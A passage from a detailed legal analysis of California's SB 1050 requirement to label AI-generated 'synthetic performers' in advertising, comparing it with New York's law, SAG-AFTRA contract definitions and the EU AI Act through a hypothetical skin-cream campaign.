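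TechNet was right about ordinary English, but this is not much of a legal objection. A legislature can give a word an unusual meaning, and section 17610 states what "prominently" means. The objection about clarity is stronger. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a figure illustrates a message or only makes the scene look lived in. Still, the definition does settle some of the questions that opponents raised in June, including whether a crowd is prominent because it fills the screen. (It is not, because none of the three tests depends on size.)

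The best defense of the reaction test is that advertisers often use silent people to make a claim believable. A narrator can promise clearer skin, but a relieved face in the mirror suggests that someone got it. Without the test, a company could hire a human to read the script and generate all the satisfied customers. The company would not have to label them as long as they stayed silent and did not demonstrate the product.

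In the sponsor's acne-cream example, a synthetic teenager appears in before-and-after pictures, where she need not speak or apply any cream. Her clear skin is meant to illustrate the claim that the cream works. The demonstration test might cover her too, but only if showing a product's effect counts as illustrating the product, so coverage may depend on the reaction test. Patack, a leading opponent, called this example a testimonial at the June hearing and said her association would probably not oppose a bill limited to such cases.

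This defense is weaker for figures who only provide atmosphere, such as a blurred stranger behind a sofa, because they don't persuade anyone to buy the product. TechNet's exemption would have covered such figures, but it would have raised the question of what counts as an endorsement. For example, a generated crowd cheering for a brand plainly shows approval without making a factual claim.

### Narrators, models, crowds and extras

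The table covers only prominence. Each figure must also meet the other tests before the ad needs a label.

| Generated figure | Prominent? | Relevant test |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen narrator | Yes | Narration |
| Silent model wearing the product in the foreground | Yes | Demonstration |
| Customer in a one-second reaction shot | Yes, if reacting to the message | Reaction |
| Stadium crowd watching a game | Probably not | None |
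| The same crowd cheering the slogan | Probably | Reaction |
| Blurred figures in a lifestyle scene | Doubtful, but usually not | Reaction |
| Extra beside a human lead | Depends on what the extra does | Any of the three |

An **unseen narrator** is the easiest case because the definition expressly includes "off-camera" narration. That term doesn't quite fit radio, but the test also covers anyone who voices the commercial message.

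There is also a practical reason not to require a visible performer, since listeners may not recognize a synthetic voice. Tim Friedlander of the National Association of Voice Actors told the Judiciary Committee that listeners in a 2025 SiriusXM survey did no better than chance at distinguishing human from synthetic voices. He did not describe the survey's methods, according to CalMatters' transcript, so it is unclear how far the result applies to commercials.

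The test covers "providing" the message as well as "voicing" it. A generated spokeswoman who lip-syncs to a human actor's recording isn't voicing the message, but viewers see her deliver it, so she probably appears prominently.

In a video ad for a coat, a generated woman silently walks toward the camera and turns around. She illustrates the product because she is in the foreground and shows how the coat hangs and moves. She does not have to speak, or do anything that only this coat makes possible, to count as illustrating it.

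A synthetic performer who wears the advertised coat at the back of a busy street scene fails the demonstration test. She can still meet the reaction test if the narrator describes the coat as warm enough for January and she is strolling comfortably through the snow.

None of the tests sets a minimum time on screen. A 30-second commercial with an otherwise human cast can still need a label because of a one-second shot of a generated face reacting with delight to the price.

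The face must be reacting to the message, though. If an insurance ad tells a short story about a clumsy dog, a generated neighbor who laughs at the dog is reacting to the story rather than the message. But if an editor moves the laugh to just after the narrator promises lower premiums, the neighbor will seem to be reacting to the promise. A court should look at the finished ad, since viewers won't know what the neighbor was originally laughing at.

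Patack raised the example of a stadium crowd at all three Assembly policy hearings. If a truck commercial includes a few seconds of a generated crowd at a football game, the crowd probably does not meet any of the tests, even if it fills the screen, because it does not demonstrate the truck, deliver the message or respond to it.

The same footage could require a label in an ad for season tickets, because the crowd would show what the customer is buying. A crowd that fills the frame is also arguably in the foreground, and it would illustrate the narration if the narrator said that 60,000 fans couldn't be wrong.

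A crowd that cheers when the slogan appears is reacting to the commercial message. The advertiser could object that the definition refers to "a" performer and that no single spectator stands out. Likeness law makes this kind of distinction, and the statutory wording in LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session* expressly applies it to crowds at sporting events.

SB 1050 has no such rule, and California's codes generally read the singular to include the plural. A cheering crowd also persuades people because it is a crowd. So the objection will probably fail, but no court has considered it. The advertiser has a better argument if the crowd is obviously cheering a touchdown and the slogan just happens to appear over the picture.

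**The human lead and the synthetic extra.** Patack also asked whether an ad would be exempt if its main focus were human actors in the foreground. The definition contains no such exemption. If a human lead recommends a bank while a synthetic extra waits in line behind her, the extra is probably not prominent, but he becomes prominent if he nods at her recommendation.

Zbur gave another example of the same problem, in which the real Jennifer Lopez performs for a stadium full of generated people. Assemblymember Sharon Quirk-Silva joked that Lopez would take up all the space, so nobody would wonder about the people behind her. The joke describes prominence in the ordinary sense, which does not decide the legal question. The fans are probably reacting to a commercial message if they scream when she holds up a bottle of perfume and says its name, but probably not if they are dancing to one of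 her songs.

**Blurred figures in a lifestyle scene** are the most doubtful case. Suppose a furniture company films a real sofa and generates a few out-of-focus people talking in the room behind it. If the narrator discusses only the fabric and the price, the people are background and the ad needs no label.

If the narrator says the sofa was "made for evenings with friends", the blurred people literally illustrate the narration. The company could reply that "prominently" should keep some of its usual meaning when the definition is unclear, and that nobody would call a blur prominent. A prosecutor could answer that the legislature required a foreground position for demonstrations but not for this use.

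The company should probably win if viewers can tell only that some people are there. Its case weakens as the picture gets sharper and viewers can see the friends laughing together on the sofa. Very heavy blur might also keep the figures from giving a realistic impression of human performers, but slight blur is normal in filmed commercials and may make the figures look more real.

### The skin-cream campaign

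The generated woman in the video is clearly prominent because she is in the foreground and demonstrates the cream on her face. She may also meet the reaction test when the narrator describes what the cream does.

The crowd behind her only stands there, so it probably isn't prominent. This doesn't matter in the current video, because the woman already triggers the label. But if the company replaced her with a human actress, the new video would need no label as long as the crowd just stood there. It would probably need one if the crowd murmured its approval of the narrator's promise.

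The well-known actor's cloned voice easily fits the wording of the narration test. But it is not a synthetic performer as long as listeners can recognize him, so its prominence has no legal effect. The generated voice in the radio spot is not any real person's voice, and it is prominent because it reads the whole sales message.

The web banner is probably outside the law because it is a still image. If a court disagreed, it would have to decide whether the woman's face is prominent in the banner. She is in the foreground. Although she neither holds the jar nor uses the cream, her face beside the product's name probably illustrates the product, because smooth skin is the result the company is selling. That would be hard to argue for most other products.

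## Who must disclose, in what words, and what follows if they do not

Section 17610(b) makes it unlawful to "create and cause to be published" an ad that lacks a required label. If the cosmetics company generates the skin-cream video in its own studio and buys the airtime, it has plainly done both. But most large brands hire agencies and many pay influencers, so one person often makes an ad and another places it.

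### Brands, agencies and influencers

Suppose an agency generates the video and hands it to the company, which buys the airtime itself. If "and" means that one person must both create and place the ad, neither has to label it, because the agency only created it and the company only placed it.

Other wording supports this literal reading. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17500* applies to anyone who will "make or disseminate or cause to be made or disseminated" a misleading statement, so any one of those acts is enough. The February draft's "use or cause to be used" was just as broad. According to the Assembly privacy committee's summary, the June version's exception for health ads referred to an entity that "creates or causes the creation of" an ad. The drafters therefore had a phrase for commissioning an ad but left it out of the main duty.

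A court will probably hold a company responsible even if it hired someone else to make the ad. Companies act through the people they hire, and a brand that orders a video, approves the script and picks the synthetic performer has created an ad in the ordinary sense of the word. Reading the law to cover only whoever physically makes the ad would also exempt many of the largest advertisers, and the law would then apply mainly to small firms that make their own ads.

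| Arrangement | Who is most likely responsible |
|---|---|
| Company generates the video and buys the airtime | Company |
| Agency generates the video and buys the airtime for the company | Agency, and probably the company |
| Agency generates the video, company buys the airtime | Probably the company, less clearly the agency |
| Influencer generates and posts a video that the company paid for | Influencer, and the company if it controlled the content |
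| Company generates the video, influencer only reposts it | Company |

An influencer who only reposts the company's video did not create it. They may instead count as an advertising medium, since that definition isn't limited to companies. If so, they would have no duty until they received a court order.

Jablon and Malouf advise businesses to add warranties and indemnities on synthetic content to their contracts with vendors and influencers. An indemnity may let the company recover its losses from an agency that left off the label, but it doesn't stop a prosecutor from suing the company.

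### Whether the advertiser has to know

An agency might tell the company that it filmed an actress when it had generated her. Section 17610(b) has no equivalent of section 17500's "known or should have been known" condition, whereas New York's law requires actual knowledge.

On its face, the California duty applies even to a company whose agency deceived it. Subdivision (f), which makes a missing label a violation of section 17500, doesn't add a knowledge test either. Liability without knowledge is not unusual in advertising law. In *Serova v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about whether Michael Jackson sang on some songs released under his name, the California Supreme Court remarked that the First Amendment "has long coexisted with no-fault false advertising laws".

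The argument is weaker in a criminal case. California courts usually presume that a crime requires a guilty state of mind even when the statute doesn't mention one. A judge could therefore require at least carelessness for a conviction but not for a civil penalty.

Few cases are likely to depend on this, because whoever generated the woman knows she is synthetic. Courts can also infer knowledge from the circumstances. In *People v Overstock* (2017), where an online retailer had advertised savings against inflated comparison prices, an appeals court inferred knowledge from the ads themselves, internal emails and customer complaints. A cosmetics company that never saw a contract or an invoice for its "actress" would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

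### Broadcasters and platforms

The February draft covered the "dissemination" of ads as well as their creation. In April the Motion Picture Association objected that this would make streaming services and broadcast networks liable for ads that other companies made. The Senate privacy committee quoted the association's argument that these services and networks "cannot possibly police advertising content" in this way. The association also pointed out that section 17502 already protects broadcasters and publishers who carry a misleading ad in good faith.

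The Senate Judiciary Committee agreed that the draft could be read this way, and Senator Ashby accepted an amendment that month. A broadcaster or platform that only carries someone else's ad now has no duty until two things have happened:

- A court has found that the ad violates the chapter, or has ordered its creator not to publish it.
- Someone has served the broadcaster or platform with the order and enough information to identify the ad.

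It must then stop showing the ad in California and stop accepting payment for it, "as soon as commercially reasonable and technically feasible". A preliminary injunction is enough to trigger this duty, so a prosecutor need not wait for a full trial. The June amendments added the exclusion for companies that cannot take an ad down, such as those that only pass a signal along.

This largely answers the association's objection, since its members no longer have to guess which faces are generated. But an unlabeled ad can stay up for weeks while a prosecutor seeks an order. According to the Governor of California, the bill prohibits "the continued use of any advertisement found to be in violation". That description is a little too broad when applied to the media, because an order served on one platform creates no duty for another.

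Subdivision (e) may also reach further than its drafters intended. It refers to an order that an ad "violates this chapter", and the chapter includes California's general rules on false advertising. If a court found that the skin-cream video made a false claim about curing eczema, a platform served with the order might have to remove the video even if it was correctly labeled. The official digest mentions only violations of the bill's own provisions, so a court could reject this reading.

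Media companies also lose their protection when they make the ad. If a local radio station writes a spot for a car dealer, generates the voice and broadcasts it, the station has both created the ad and caused its publication, so it should include the label without waiting for an order. The good-faith exemption in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17502* is unlikely to help, because the station knows where the voice came from and the exemption is limited to "this article", while SB 1050 is in a different one.

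### The words of the label

The label must use wording "substantially similar" to one of two phrases:

- "this performance features a synthetic performer"
- "no human performer is depicted"

"This ad features an AI-generated performer" probably meets the disclosure requirement, but "Made with AI" probably doesn't, because it could refer to the script or the background music. A platform's automatic AI notice may have the same problem and may be easy to overlook, so advertisers shouldn't rely on it.

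**Ads with both human and synthetic performers.** If a human actress recommends a bank while a generated customer nods behind her, "no human performer is depicted" is false. The advertiser should use the first phrase or something more precise, such as "the customer is a synthetic performer". The first phrase is accurate, but viewers can't tell from it which of the two is artificial, and some may wrongly suspect the actress.

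The first phrase is also safer for the skin-cream video. The second is literally true, since nobody in the picture is human, but it may confuse a listener who recognizes the famous narrator.

### Where the label goes and how long it lasts

The February draft required the label to appear "in close proximity to the synthetic performer", for long enough that a reasonable consumer would understand the performer wasn't real. TechNet complained that this forced a 55-character text onto the face of every ad. That was the length of the draft's longer phrase, which then included the words "synthetic digital performer". Advertisers could always choose the shorter phrase, which has 30 characters.

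The June amendments dropped the rules on proximity and duration but kept the general standard of a "clear and conspicuous disclosure". The disclosure must be difficult to miss, easy to understand and presented so that a reasonable consumer would "notice, read, and comprehend" it in its setting. TechNet had asked for a looser rule under which a disclosure only had to be "readily accessible", which might have allowed a label behind a link even though consumers could easily miss it.

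The company could therefore put its label at the top of the screen while the woman stands at the bottom. Showing the label only in the last two seconds of a video that most people skip after five would be risky. Tiny gray text on a white bathroom wall would not meet the requirement wherever it appeared. The statute doesn't expressly require the label to be inside the ad, so a large notice directly above the video might be enough. But the notice could disappear when someone shares the video.

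Taken literally, the definition would make it impossible to label an audio ad lawfully, because listeners can't "read" a notice. The word "read" dates from the February draft, and the legislature didn't change it when it brought audio ads back into the bill in June.

A court should accept a spoken label. The definition takes account of "the medium, format, and context", and the legislature can't have meant to ban every audio ad with a prominent synthetic voice when it added audio ads to the law. The announcer must still speak slowly enough for listeners to understand. "Depicted" is an odd word for a voice, so "this performance features a synthetic performer" suits the skin-cream radio spot better.

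The word "read" is a reason to show the label on screen in a video, even if the narrator also says it. Many people watch social media videos with the sound off.

### Civil penalties and the misdemeanor

Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 for each violation under the Unfair Competition Law (Counsel Stack, *California § 17206*, 2026). The False Advertising Law has a separate penalty of up to $2,500 for violating "any provision of this chapter" (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*), and section 17610 is in that chapter. *People v Overstock* confirms that the two penalties are cumulative, so the maximum is probably $5,000 per violation.

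Subdivision (f) provides that a violation "may" be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law. An advertiser could object that it mentions no other route, but "may" doesn't exclude others.

The second statute also lets more offices seek penalties. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the Attorney General, district attorneys, and only some city attorneys and county counsels can do so. Section 17536 extends this power to every city attorney and county counsel. The penalties go to state or local government for consumer protection work and can help fund later cases.

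The misdemeanor carries up to six months in county jail, a fine of up to $2,500, or both. Section 17534 extends criminal liability to employees and agents who violate the chapter (Counsel Stack, *California § 17534*, 2026), so a prosecutor could in theory charge the person at the agency who removed the label. Prosecutors will probably prefer civil suits in most cases, because civil violations are easier to prove and can bring in far more money.

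A court can also order an advertiser to stop. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17535.5* sets a penalty of up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of such an order under the False Advertising Law, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

### How many violations one ad makes

Suppose the skin-cream video runs without a label for 30 days, and Californians watch it two million times and buy 5,000 jars through it. The maximum penalty depends almost entirely on what a court counts as one violation.

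| One violation for each | Violations | Maximum under one statute | Maximum under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement | 1 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| Day | 30 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| Sale | 5,000 | $12.5 million | $25 million |
| View | 2 million | $5 billion | $10 billion |

Section 17610 doesn't specify a method for counting violations when setting penalties. The trial court in *People v Overstock* considered counting viewers, sales or days, and chose days partly because the other methods would have produced penalties of at least hundreds of millions of dollars. It imposed $3,500 a day for the earlier period and $2,000 a day for the later one, for a total of $6,828,000.

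Other courts have counted individual communications. According to Severson's *People v. Ashford University, LLC* (2024), a trial court penalized a university $9 for each misleading sales call, about $22 million in total, though it wrongly included some of the calls. In Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*, a trial court found 153,351 violations of one statute and 121,844 of the other in the marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The penalties, at $1,250 per violation, came to nearly $344 million. The appeals court found only one error. ATRA, a group that campaigns against what it sees as excessive litigation, called such penalties "near limitless".

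These cases involved false claims about prices, education and medical risks. A missing label on an otherwise honest cosmetics ad is much less serious, and courts must set the penalty for each violation based on factors such as seriousness, willfulness and the defendant's wealth. A court that counted each view as a violation could impose a fraction of a cent per view. But it is more natural to count violations by day or by separate placement, because section 17610(b) prohibits causing an ad's publication and doesn't mention how many people see it.

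TechNet's warning about "uncapped per-impression penalties" therefore describes the worst case. New York avoids much of this uncertainty by fixing penalties at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones (Huamani, 2026, *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*).

### The cure period and other rejected limits

In June, TechNet asked for a $25,000 cap on civil penalties and argued that this would still deter violations. It probably wouldn't deter a large brand, because it is less than the virtual influencer Lu of Magalu earns for one post.

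The coalition also wanted businesses to have time to fix mistakes, "such as 30 days following written notice", before anyone could sue. This would have helped a small shop that had never heard of the law. But many campaigns last less than a month, so an advertiser could have left off the label, waited for the notice and finished the campaign before the 30 days ran out.

TechNet's strongest request was for a safe harbor for businesses that made a reasonable, documented decision that an ad needed no label. Careful lawyers could disagree about how several of the statute's tests apply, such as whether a stock avatar is recognizable as the actor behind it. The chaptered text includes neither the safe harbor nor the other two limits TechNet requested. Courts consider willfulness, so records of a good-faith decision can still reduce a penalty, but they don't prevent a lawsuit.

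### Who is likely to sue

The legislature also declined TechNet's request to abolish private suits. To sue, private plaintiffs must have suffered an injury and "lost money or property as a result of" the violation, under *Business and Professions Code section 17535* (Public.Law). They can seek restitution, the return of money the company took from them, and a court order against the ad. They can't collect civil penalties or damages, according to the California Attorney General's *Elder Abuse Laws (Civil - Private Actions)*.

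A viewer who never bought the cream has no case. A buyer would have to show that the missing label cost them money, for example because they would not have bought the cream if they had known the woman was synthetic. Even then, the court might order a refund of only part of the price if the cream worked as advertised.

The Assembly privacy committee concluded from these limits that the cases would come "almost exclusively" from public prosecutors. But TechNet predicted "opportunistic litigation" by private plaintiffs, and Jablon and Malouf thought private plaintiffs might have a broader enforcement framework than in New York. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned of "significant to major cost pressure" on the courts if the bill led to more civil filings, but it didn't estimate how many there would be or who would bring them.

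The committee is probably right about ads whose only fault is a missing label. Its prediction is less convincing when the synthetic performer plays a satisfied customer, since buyers can plausibly say they paid for the cream because it seemed to have worked for her. They can also sue as a class. If the 5,000 jars cost $40 each, full refunds would total $200,000, more than the maximum penalty under both statutes if a court counts violations by the day.

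Lawyers for such buyers will probably cite the missing label alongside an ordinary false advertising claim about what the cream does. They may also send demand letters to companies that would rather settle than pay for a trial, and those settlements may never appear in court records. Prosecutors have limited staff, so they are more likely to pursue large or repeated violations, especially if an unlabeled performer helps sell something harmful.

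## How New York's law and actors' contracts define the same term

A company that runs the skin-cream campaign nationally must also follow New York's law, which took effect almost seven months before California's. Both states use the term "synthetic performer" and seem to have taken much of their wording from contracts that SAG-AFTRA negotiated with film studios and advertisers. But they kept different parts of that wording, so an ad can need a label in one state but not the other.

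### New York's section 396-b

Section 396-b of New York's General Business Law dates from 1965 and originally dealt with merchants who advertised without revealing that they were dealers. The governor signed the amendment on synthetic performers on 11 December 2025, and it took effect on 9 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law requiring advertisements to disclose the use of a synthetic performer* (2025). The table compares the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) with California's chaptered text on GovBuddy.

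| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Generative AI or "a software algorithm" | Generative AI |
| Impression of a human performance | Must be intended | Must be created, and "realistic" |
| Identity | Not recognizable as a natural "performer" | Not recognizable as a natural "person" |
| Audio-only ads | Exempt | Covered |
| Still images | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
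| Prominence | No requirement | Any one of three uses |
| Advertiser's knowledge | "Actual knowledge" | No requirement in the text |
| Label | Conspicuous, in the ad, no set wording | Conspicuous, close to one of two phrases |
| AI used only for translation | Exempt | Exempt, as are accessibility features |
| Ads for expressive works | Exempt if the use is consistent | Exempt if the use is consistent |
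| Broadcasters and platforms | Exempt | No duty until served with a court order |
| Penalty | $1,000, then $5,000 | Up to $2,500 under each of two statutes, and a misdemeanor |

New York's technology test is much broader than California's because it includes "a software algorithm," which covers ordinary computer graphics. An ad showing a lifelike woman whom an artist modeled by hand can therefore need a label in New York but not in California.

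New York's definition depends on what the advertiser intended, while California's depends on the impression the figure gives, so either can cover a figure that the other may not. Suppose the cosmetics company orders an obviously animated spokeswoman, but the finished figure looks like a real person on a phone screen. California's definition covers her, but the company can argue in New York that it never intended that impression. If the company instead wants a convincing actress and gets a figure with distorted fingers that nobody mistakes for a real person, New York's definition still covers the figure but California's does not.

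The first argument will rarely succeed, because a court can infer intent from the result. A company that saw how lifelike an ad was before running it will struggle to show that it intended a different impression.

New York's duty falls on someone who deals in a product or service and "produces or creates" an ad for it. An outside agency doesn't deal in the product it advertises, so it may have no duty of its own. The company that hired the agency could then argue that the agency created the ad. The older part of the section expressly covers anyone who causes an ad to be made, but the new part omits those words. California's law has a similar gap.

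According to the bill's official justification, which the law firm MSK quotes, unlabeled synthetic performers and manipulated media "contribute to a false news narrative". That is an odd reason for a law that covers only advertising. The justification also refers to content that people are "viewing", which is consistent with the exemption for audio ads but doesn't explain it.

### Ads that need a label in only one state

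**An AI-voiced radio spot.** The skin-cream radio spot needs a spoken label in California. New York requires nothing, because it exempts audio advertisements altogether.

If the company uses the same generated voice to narrate filmed footage of the cream, New York's exemption for audio ads no longer applies. The better reading is that New York still requires no label, because an unseen narrator gives an audio performance. New York's definition requires an "audiovisual and/or visual performance" and doesn't mention voices. A prosecutor could argue that the narration is part of an audiovisual ad. California's law plainly covers the narrator.

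Suppose the company replaces the woman in its video with a human actress and keeps the generated crowd behind her. California probably requires no label for a crowd that only stands there. New York's law has no prominence test, so it probably requires a label if the company means the crowd to look like human extras and knows that AI generated it.

New York's law can therefore also cover the blurry background figures that TechNet wanted California to exempt.

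The still banner with the generated woman's face probably needs a label in New York, provided a motionless portrait counts as a "visual performance", but probably doesn't need one in California. New York's labeling duty applies to an ad "in any medium or media". The exemption for companies that only carry ads lists newspapers, magazines and billboards, and listing them would be unnecessary if the law covered only video.

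The accessibility exemption makes less difference than it appears from the table. A generated interpreter that signs a human actor's lines is arguably translating them, since American Sign Language is its own language. New York's translation exemption may therefore cover the interpreter too.

Jablon and Malouf warn companies not to assume that complying in one state satisfies the other. They are right about which ads need a label, but the warning matters less for the label itself, because New York doesn't prescribe any wording. A conspicuous notice inside the ad that uses one of California's phrases should satisfy both laws, and a national advertiser could put it on every ad that either state covers.

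### New York's fines

New York's fines are fixed, but the total is less predictable because the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, as Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* points out. Each ad, each placement or each day could count as one.

If the skin-cream video runs without a label for 30 days and the whole run counts as one violation, New York's fine is $1,000. If each day counts as a separate violation, the first costs $1,000 and the other 29 cost $5,000 each, for a total of $146,000. California's maximum for the same 30 days is probably $150,000, but a California court can impose much less. New York's text sets exact amounts instead of maximums, so how violations are counted matters even more there.

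New York's statute doesn't name an enforcer or expressly let private parties sue. Croke Fairchild expects the attorney general to enforce it under that office's general powers, and McDermott also considers this likely in *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*. The misdemeanor in section 396-b is part of the older rules on dealers, so leaving out the label is not a crime.

### SAG-AFTRA's three definitions

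The union's contracts used the term first. The 2023 agreement with the film and television studios, reproduced in SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), defines a synthetic performer as a "digitally-created asset" that meets four conditions:

1. It is intended to create, and does create, "the clear impression" of a natural performer whom nobody could identify.
2. No natural person voices it.
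3. It is not a digital replica.
4. The production has not employed a natural performer in the role.

The union bulletin *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (SAG-AFTRA, 2024) explained that such a character must be "wholly synthetic", so one voiced by a live performer doesn't count.

The 2025 commercials contract between SAG-AFTRA (2025) and the Joint Policy Committee, which bargains for advertisers and their agencies, kept the first three conditions, dropped the fourth, and added a requirement that the producer know, or should know, that the figure is not recognizable as an identifiable human performer. New York's knowledge test differs because it concerns whether the advertiser actually knows that the ad contains a synthetic performer.

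The 2026 agreement with the studios shortened the term to "Synthetic", according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). The summary gives no reason, but the change fits the union's position that only humans perform. The commercials contract already stated that "performer" had always referred only to humans. California enacted a law using the older term, "synthetic performer", four months after the summary appeared.

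| Condition | 2023 studios | 2025 commercials | 2026 studios | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to give the impression of a human performer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Actually gives that impression | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Not recognizable as a real performer or person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human voice | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Not a digital replica | Yes | Yes | Not in the summary | No | No |
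| No human employed in the role | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

The contracts' definition requires both intent and effect, but New York kept only intent and California kept only effect. New York also kept the phrases "digitally created asset" and "identifiable natural performer" almost unchanged, while California's final text has neither.

### What the states left out

The missing conditions matter when a human contributes to a generated performance. If a live actress records lines for the generated woman in the skin-cream video, the generated woman is not a synthetic performer under any of the three contracts, but she can still be one under both states' definitions.

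If the company instead hires an actress to perform the movements and uses AI to replace her face and body, whether the figure counts as a synthetic performer depends on the contract. The 2023 definition excludes the figure because the company has employed someone in the role. The commercials contract has no such condition, so the figure can count as long as no human voices it. Both states can require a label.

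The contracts' definition of "synthetic performer" also excludes an avatar copied from an unknown actor, because the contracts treat it as a digital replica. Such an avatar probably counts as a synthetic performer under both statutes.

These differences make sense because the contracts protect performers' work and pay, while the statutes protect viewers from being misled. If a human voices the character or plays the role, the production has hired a performer, which at least partly meets the union's concern. But a viewer who thinks the woman used the cream is just as mistaken whoever recorded her voice.

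The consequences of meeting each definition also differ. Under the commercials contract, a producer may not use a synthetic performer mainly or materially to save money on human performers. If the commercial also has a human in a principal on-camera role, the producer must pay one and a half session fees, plus benefit-plan contributions. If every performer is synthetic, the producer and the union negotiate what contribution, if any, is due. These terms on synthetic performers don't require the producer to tell viewers anything.

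The 2023 studio agreement required studios only to give the union notice and a chance to bargain. In 2026 the studios added that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The contract doesn't define that phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. The Assembly privacy committee wrote that the agreement "bars" synthetic performers without such value, which is a little stronger than a statement of intent. But the union can take violations to arbitration, and damages may exceed what a human would have earned. Screen Daily reported that 91.4% of voting union members favored ratifying the 2026 agreement.

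### Why industry wanted the contract's wording

In its letter of 8 June 2026, TechNet asked California to adopt the definition from the commercials contract, calling it a "negotiated industry standard" that would reduce uncertainty and leave out incidental uses of production technology.

The request had some merit because advertisers bound by the contract already have to identify synthetic performers to make the required payments, and a single definition would have let them use the same check for the label. The contract also expressly excludes conventional computer graphics and visual effects from its definition of generative AI. California soon narrowed its own technology wording, though it did not adopt the rest of the contract's wording.

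The contract's wording would also have narrowed the law. Prosecutors would have had to prove both intent and effect, and advertisers could have avoided the label by hiring a human to voice a generated face. The law would probably have excluded stock avatars copied from unknown actors as well. TechNet didn't mention these consequences in its letter.

The contract definition wouldn't have solved every problem the group raised. The contract's rules on generative AI also apply to extras, so a clearly visible generated crowd can count as synthetic performers. The letter's redraft of the bill left out the contract's conditions on intent and a human voice.

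SAG-AFTRA sponsored a bill with a broader definition than the one it had negotiated. These positions are compatible because a union can accept a narrow definition in exchange for pay and still want a broader one for a public label. SAG-AFTRA told the Assembly privacy committee that disclosure would give advertisers and consumers "a clear choice" about replacing human performers. Under a broader definition, more ads need the label, so advertisers face that choice more often.

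### The EU's "deep fake"

The European Union's AI Act also requires disclosure in some ads, but its test is almost the reverse of California's. Under Article 50(4), which has applied since 2 August 2026, a company that uses AI to produce a "deep fake" must disclose that the content is artificially generated or manipulated. Article 3(60) limits the term to image, audio or video content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

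The actor's cloned voice in the skin-cream video easily fits this definition, and his consent doesn't change that. He is therefore the clearest case for disclosure in Europe, although he is the only performer in the video who needs no label in California or New York.

The generated woman probably isn't a deep fake by herself, because she doesn't resemble any existing person. Someone could argue that "existing persons" means people in general, so that any lifelike human figure counts. The Act's recitals give this reading some support by listing consumer deception among the risks of generated content. But this reading would leave the word "existing" with almost no effect.

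An ad with an invented person can still be a deep fake because of something else in it. If AI generates a woman in front of the Eiffel Tower, the video resembles an existing place. A generated picture of the company's real jar resembles an existing object, though it is less clear that an accurate picture "falsely" appears authentic. A regulator would find the word "events" less useful, because a demonstration that never took place isn't an existing event.

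The Act directs the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 50. The guidelines don't bind courts, but regulators are likely to follow them, so a company planning a European campaign should check how they treat invented people. Article 50(2) separately requires makers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, whether or not it shows a real person.

The table shows which figures and voices meet each definition. For the two states, it also shows whether the ad needs a label because of them. The EU column does not cover the jar or the setting.

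| Figure or voice | California | New York | Commercials contract | EU deep fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated woman applying the cream | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| The same woman with a live actress's voice | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Clone of the well-known actor's voice | No | No | No | Yes |
| Generated crowd standing behind a human lead | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Probably not |
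| Generated voice in the radio spot | Yes | No | Probably | Probably not |
| Generated face on the still banner | Probably not | Probably | No | Probably not |

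## Whether ads that mislead no one should need a label

Even if every buyer of the skin cream says it made no difference whether the woman in the video was real, the company has still broken the law by leaving off the label. Section 17610(b) has no test of deception or of materiality, which is whether a fact would be likely to affect a reasonable consumer's decision to buy.

Opponents objected to labeling such ads from the spring until the final votes. In their August floor alert, they complained that the bill mandated labels for "advertisements that deceive no one". After the signing, MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026) quoted the ad industry's argument that the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech". Anyone who challenges the law in court is likely to start with the same objection.

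### The rejected deception test

In June, TechNet proposed requiring labels only for synthetic performers used in a way "likely to deceive a reasonable consumer regarding a material claim or characteristic" of the product. Under this wording, an ad for face cream wouldn't need a label just because listeners mistook its generated announcer for a human, since that mistake isn't about the cream. A video ad with a generated woman would probably still need one if viewers believed the cream had smoothed her face.

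TechNet argued that California advertising law has always tied disclosure to a risk of material deception. That is true of the general rule in section 17500 and roughly true of the state's 2018 bot law, section 17941, which forbids using a bot to sell something online only if the user intends to mislead people about its artificial identity and deceive them about the content.

But lawmakers often require a fixed disclosure regardless of whether a particular ad would mislead anyone. CalMatters records that Tim Friedlander, the voice actors' representative, reminded the Assembly Judiciary Committee of the notices in ads for car leases, credit and sweepstakes. A dealer that advertises a monthly lease payment must also give other terms of the lease, even if its customers would have asked about them anyway.

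The amendment would also have made the new disclosure section largely repeat section 17500, though TechNet's representative described the coalition's requests as "narrow technical fixes". Section 17500 already generally prohibits an ad that is likely to deceive people about a material feature of a product if the seller knew or should have known that it was misleading. The amended section would mainly have added a prescribed label and dropped the knowledge requirement.

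Still, the opponents had a fair point about legal risk. Assemblymember Carl DeMaio told the privacy committee that many people who make things with AI don't know every California rule. He wanted to know what the public would get in return for that risk, a question that is easy to answer for some ads.

### The acne cream and the "real customer" rule

SAG-AFTRA's acne-cream ad with the synthetic teenager is the easiest case. Viewers will take the "after" picture as evidence that the cream works, but it doesn't show a real person whose acne was treated.

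Even Melissa Patack of the Motion Picture Association, in CalMatters' transcript, would probably have accepted a law limited to testimonials like this one.

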